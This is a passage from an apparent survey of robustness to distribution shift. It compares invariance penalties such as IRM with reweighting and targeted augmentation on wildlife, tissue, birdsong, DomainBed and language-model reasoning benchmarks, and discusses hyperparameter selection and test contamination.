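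Zhang and Ranganath's other experiments support parts of NuRD's design. Penalising the joint dependence of the label and representation on the nuisance worked better than penalising the representation's dependence alone. Using the image border as the nuisance worked about as well as using the recorded background. When the detector used the classifier's output, discarding examples to balance the groups worked as well as weighting for detecting unfamiliar objects, but it lowered accuracy on birds. The full method was less reliable with detectors that use the representation. It gave no clear benefit on coloured digits, and its results on portraits varied widely when the correlation was strong.

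### Wildlife, tissue and birdsong

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, point out that some features that vary between environments are worth keeping. In pictures from camera traps, the exact arrangement of trees is irrelevant, but the type of habitat is informative because wild elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. They therefore create altered copies of the training examples in which only the irrelevant features change. They call these targeted augmentations and test them on three tasks:

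- The wildlife task is to identify species in pictures from new cameras, after training on 243 others. The program cuts out each animal and pastes it onto an empty picture from a camera that has also recorded that species.
- The tissue task is to recognise tumours in samples from a new hospital, after training on three others. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so the program randomly varies the strength of the stains.
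- The birdsong task is to identify 31 species in recordings from three new microphones, after training on nine others. The program pastes each call into a recording without birds from the same region, then imitates different microphone settings.

The table shows performance in the new environments, measured by accuracy for tissue and by macro F1 for the other two. Macro F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of animals found, and weights rare and common species equally.

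| Training method | Wildlife | Tissue | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| CORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| Domain-adversarial | 28.6 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Mixing images across environments (LISA) | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

IRM, CORAL and domain-adversarial training never beat ordinary training by more than half a point. On tissue they score slightly below it, but the gaps are too small to mean much given standard errors of two to three points. Targeted augmentation's lead is much larger than those standard errors.

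Gao and colleagues also tried pasting animals and calls onto any empty background, whatever the habitat. This is the closest of their methods to the nuisance-randomised distribution, since the background then carries almost no information about the species. It scored 34.7 on wildlife and 33.7 on birdsong, which is 1.8 and 4.1 points lower than when they took habitat into account. But it still beat IRM by 6.9 and 5.4 points, so even somewhat excessive randomisation worked better than the penalties on these tasks.

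#### Why the penalties had little to work with

A linear model in the same paper helps explain the results. Each environment has some useful attributes, such as habitat, and some useless ones, such as particular trees, drawn independently of each other. With few environments, every habitat comes with its own trees, so a model can use the trees to recognise the camera and infer the habitat, but this fails at a new camera.

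Let $C$ be the extra error from ignoring every feature that varies between environments, compared with the best possible predictor. Suppose there are $D$ training environments and $p$ such features, with $D < p$, and unlimited data from each environment. Gao and colleagues prove that the average extra error of ordinary training is at least

$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right).$$

With 5 useful features, 500 useless ones and 50 environments, this is 90% of $C$. Randomising all the features gives an extra error of exactly $C$, however many environments there are. Randomising only the useless features (targeted augmentation) makes the extra error shrink roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once $D$ is large compared with the number of useful features. Targeted augmentation therefore reduces the number of environments needed, and needing many environments is the main difficulty for IRM.

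IRM would also discard the habitat in this model. Habitat hardly varies at one camera, so it helps to distinguish cameras but not pictures from the same camera. For a single habitat feature with mean $\mu$ in one environment and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight in that environment, without a constant term, is its true weight multiplied by

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this factor is 0.91 where $\mu = 1$ and 0.47 where $\mu = 0.3$. The best classifier differs between environments, so the feature fails IRM's test even though it is useful in all of them.

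The theory assumes unlimited data within each environment, but real datasets are finite. In simulations, randomising all the varying features beat ordinary training only when there were few examples and few environments. The wildlife and birdsong results resemble that case.

#### A better starting model

Gao and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. Without augmentation, the original networks had scored 65.2% on tissue and 30.2 on wildlife. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP reached 96.0% and 43.5, and targeted augmentation raised these scores to 97.1% and 45.5. Changing the model therefore helped more than changing the backgrounds or stains, and it left much less for augmentation to improve. The gap between the two families may also be smaller with CLIP, but Gao and colleagues did not report IRM's performance with it.

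### Broad benchmarks and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 because researchers had tested domain generalisation methods under inconsistent conditions. They compared nine methods, including ERM, on seven image collections. They tried 20 random settings of each method for every hidden environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average.

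They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven collections and over the three environments of Colored MNIST, each used in turn as the test environment.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all | IRM, all | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
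| Each training environment, held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM clearly beat ERM on Colored MNIST only when the researchers used test data to choose IRM's settings. Models that use colour score better on held-out training examples, so choosing settings with those examples favours such models. Holding out each training environment in turn leaves only one for training, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with.

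When the nuisance is recorded, researchers can choose settings on weighted held-out data, as Makar and colleagues did. Zhang and Ranganath picked the model with the lowest loss on such data. Gao and colleagues instead chose settings for the wildlife and tissue tasks using whole cameras and a hospital that were separate from those in the final test. This is fair, but it requires labelled data from another environment. Every method had ten tuning runs, so the penalties' poor results on these tasks are unlikely to come from being tuned less than the other methods.

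DomainBed's ERM baseline already used data augmentation, so the benchmark's result does not show that specialised training is useless, as is sometimes assumed. Except on the two datasets of digits, every method trained on images with random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way of removing features. The benchmark therefore measures how much a penalty adds to generic randomisation, which in 2020 was very little.

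#### Newer networks

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested their gradient and curvature penalties on five of the seven collections, using a small vision transformer, a newer type of network. They used test data to choose the settings. ERM averaged 69.2%, CORAL 68.7%, Fishr 71.2% and their own method 71.5%. About two thirds of their method's lead over ERM came from Colored MNIST, where it scored 62.5% against 54.5%, and on the other four collections it led by about one point on average.

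The choice of network mattered more than adding a penalty. On camera-trap pictures, ERM with the small transformer reached 36.5%, compared with 52.7% for the older network in the original DomainBed study under a similar selection rule. The two studies differ in other ways, but the 16-point gap is far larger than the two-point gap between the penalties and ERM on those pictures.

Chen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained models, after removing unstable directions with the ISR-Mean method described earlier. With CLIP features, their method raised worst-group accuracy over ERM from 84.6% to 86.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.2% to 74.2% on CelebA. Fishr did almost as well on Waterbirds but fell below ERM on CelebA. With features from the language model BERT, Fishr did best on MultiNLI, at 71.6% compared with 68.8% for ERM. ERM used the same processed features,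 so the differences from ERM show only the effect of the final penalty.

Wei and colleagues report that their contrastive method beat the best earlier methods on five standard benchmarks, even without labels for which environment each image came from. Much of its advantage may therefore come from stronger changes to the images and from the pretrained representation, neither of which requires comparing environments.

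### Does the ranking depend on the type of shift?

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image collections. They used three kinds of training data: one where the label was correlated with a recorded attribute, such as colour, one where some values of the attribute were rare, and one where some values never appeared. In the test data, all combinations of label and attribute were equally common.

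The methods included IRM, CORAL, domain-adversarial training and CycleGAN. CycleGAN is a network that provides a learned way of randomising the nuisance, by translating an image so that it shows a different value of the attribute, such as another hospital's staining. The standard networks, including the baseline, already resampled the training data to favour rare combinations.

When label and attribute were correlated, CycleGAN improved on the baseline most consistently, though generic augmentation and pretraining on a large image collection also helped consistently. When some attribute values were rare, pretraining helped most consistently, and CycleGAN, generic augmentation and most domain generalisation methods gave smaller gains. Wiles and colleagues conclude that no method is best across all datasets and shifts, and that there is no easy way to pick one in advance.

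The penalties partly explain this pattern, because they force the representation to match across attribute values. This discards useful features when the attribute is correlated with the label, but not when some of its values are merely rare. Editing the attribute avoids this loss, as long as the edited image still shows the right object.

#### Benchmarks where the shortcut still works

Ignoring a nuisance can improve a method's benchmark score only if relying on that nuisance causes errors on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. The others mainly test diversity shift, discussed in an earlier section, so IRM has little chance to improve results on DomainBed.

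One sign of the problem is that scores in familiar and new environments are closely related. On the wildlife task, earlier research found that the two scores fall close to a straight line when plotted for models of different sizes. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, IRM scored lowest on both familiar and new cameras (39.4 and 27.8), and targeted augmentation scored highest on both (50.2 and 36.5). On Colored MNIST the relation is reversed, because a model that relies on colour does best in training and worst in the test. If features that help in familiar environments usually help in new ones too, a penalty that removes some of them must reduce performance more than it improves it.

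Models trained with the penalties scored higher on new cameras than the line would predict from their scores on familiar ones, an advantage researchers call effective robustness. But most of the penalties still led to lower scores on new cameras than ordinary training did. Generic augmentation raised scores on both familiar and new cameras, as the line would predict, while targeted augmentation raised scores on new cameras by more than that.

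*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) adds a misleading correlation to tissue samples and satellite images by selecting which examples to train on. At the strongest setting, one environment supplies only examples with one label and another supplies only examples with the other. Networks trained with labels lost accuracy as the shift became more extreme. Self-supervised networks, which learn their representation without labels, did best under the most extreme shift. This result is useful for cases where no training examples break the correlation, which leaves reweighting with none to upweight. However, the results discussed here do not directly test NuRD or IRM.

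### Did the methods receive the same information?

In most of these comparisons, the methods that randomised the nuisance knew more than the methods that compared environments.

| Task | Known to the method that randomises or reweights | Known to IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | Background of each picture | Background, used as an environment label |
| Wildlife | Outline of each animal, empty pictures, and the camera | Camera |
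| Tissue | How the stains absorb light | Hospital |
| Birdsong | Position of each call, empty recordings, and the region | Microphone |

For wildlife, the outlines came from existing detection software, so nobody had to draw them for this experiment. For tissue, the method did not need hospital labels for the samples. But in both cases, someone had to know which features were safe to change, so the large gains reflect both that knowledge and the algorithm.

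A fairer test of the algorithms would give IRM the same knowledge in a form it can use, such as by dividing the examples into environments according to whether the nuisance agrees with the label, as the previous section described. Neither of the two direct comparisons gave IRM such environments. Their results still matter to someone choosing whether to record the nuisance or the source, because that person cares about the whole procedure.

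Some methods also use more information than their descriptions suggest. Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model, then gives more weight to the examples that the model gets wrong. Training requires no nuisance labels, but Puli and colleagues point out that users need them to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to add. A comparison that counts only the labels used in training would understate how much the method relies on nuisance labels.

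### Reasoning in language models

A language model that can solve an arithmetic problem about money may fail on the same arithmetic in a problem about medicine. Here the subject matter is the nuisance and the logical structure is the stable feature. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) combines learning stable features with randomising the nuisance.

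They first randomise each problem's subject. GPT-4.5, a large language model, reduces the problem to a graph of its logical steps, then writes versions about mathematics, medicine, law and science. Every logical structure appears in all four subjects, much as every film plot appeared in both a positive and a negative review in the edited data described earlier.

They then compare the subjects during training. A smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, learns from worked solutions to the four versions. For each entry $d$ of its weight matrices, the method computes the average gradient $\bar g_d$ over the versions and the variance $V_d$ between them, and replaces the ordinary update by

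$$\bar g_d\, e^{-\tau V_d}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, a variance of 0.1 leaves 95% of the update and a variance of 4 leaves 14%. Entries on which the four subjects differ widely therefore change little. A final step compresses the result into the small set of weights adjusted in fine-tuning.

On unfamiliar problems from four benchmarks, average accuracy was 63.8% for ERM, 66.7% for IRM, 67.3% for V-REx and 77.0% for the full method. Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They ran these tests on three benchmarks, and the table shows the averages.

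| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.5% |
| One subject only | 66.2% |
| IRM | 68.7% |
| V-REx | 69.3% |
| Unrelated problems grouped together, with the gradient mask | 73.0% |
| Four versions of each problem, no mask | 74.6% |
| Four versions of each problem, with the mask | 78.8% |

Moving from one subject to four raised accuracy by 8.4 points without a mask, and the mask added another 4.1, so varied data accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Applying the mask to groups of unrelated problems gave a lower score than using matched versions without a mask. Gradients from unrelated problems differ because of their logic as well as their subject, so the mask can suppress what the model should learn.

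The figures for IRM and V-REx probably understate what those penalties can do. Training on all four versions without a mask is ERM on the rewritten problems, yet it scored nine points higher than the row labelled ERM. That row's result evidently came from training on different data, and the IRM and V-REx results probably did too. Comparing the penalties with the mask would require training all of them on the same rewritten problems.

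Rewritten problems also make it easy to contaminate a test. When Cheng and colleagues allowed different versions of one problem to appear in both the training and test data, accuracy rose by about ten points, because the model had already seen the logical structure of the test problem. For their main results, they kept all versions of a problem together in either the training data or the test data.
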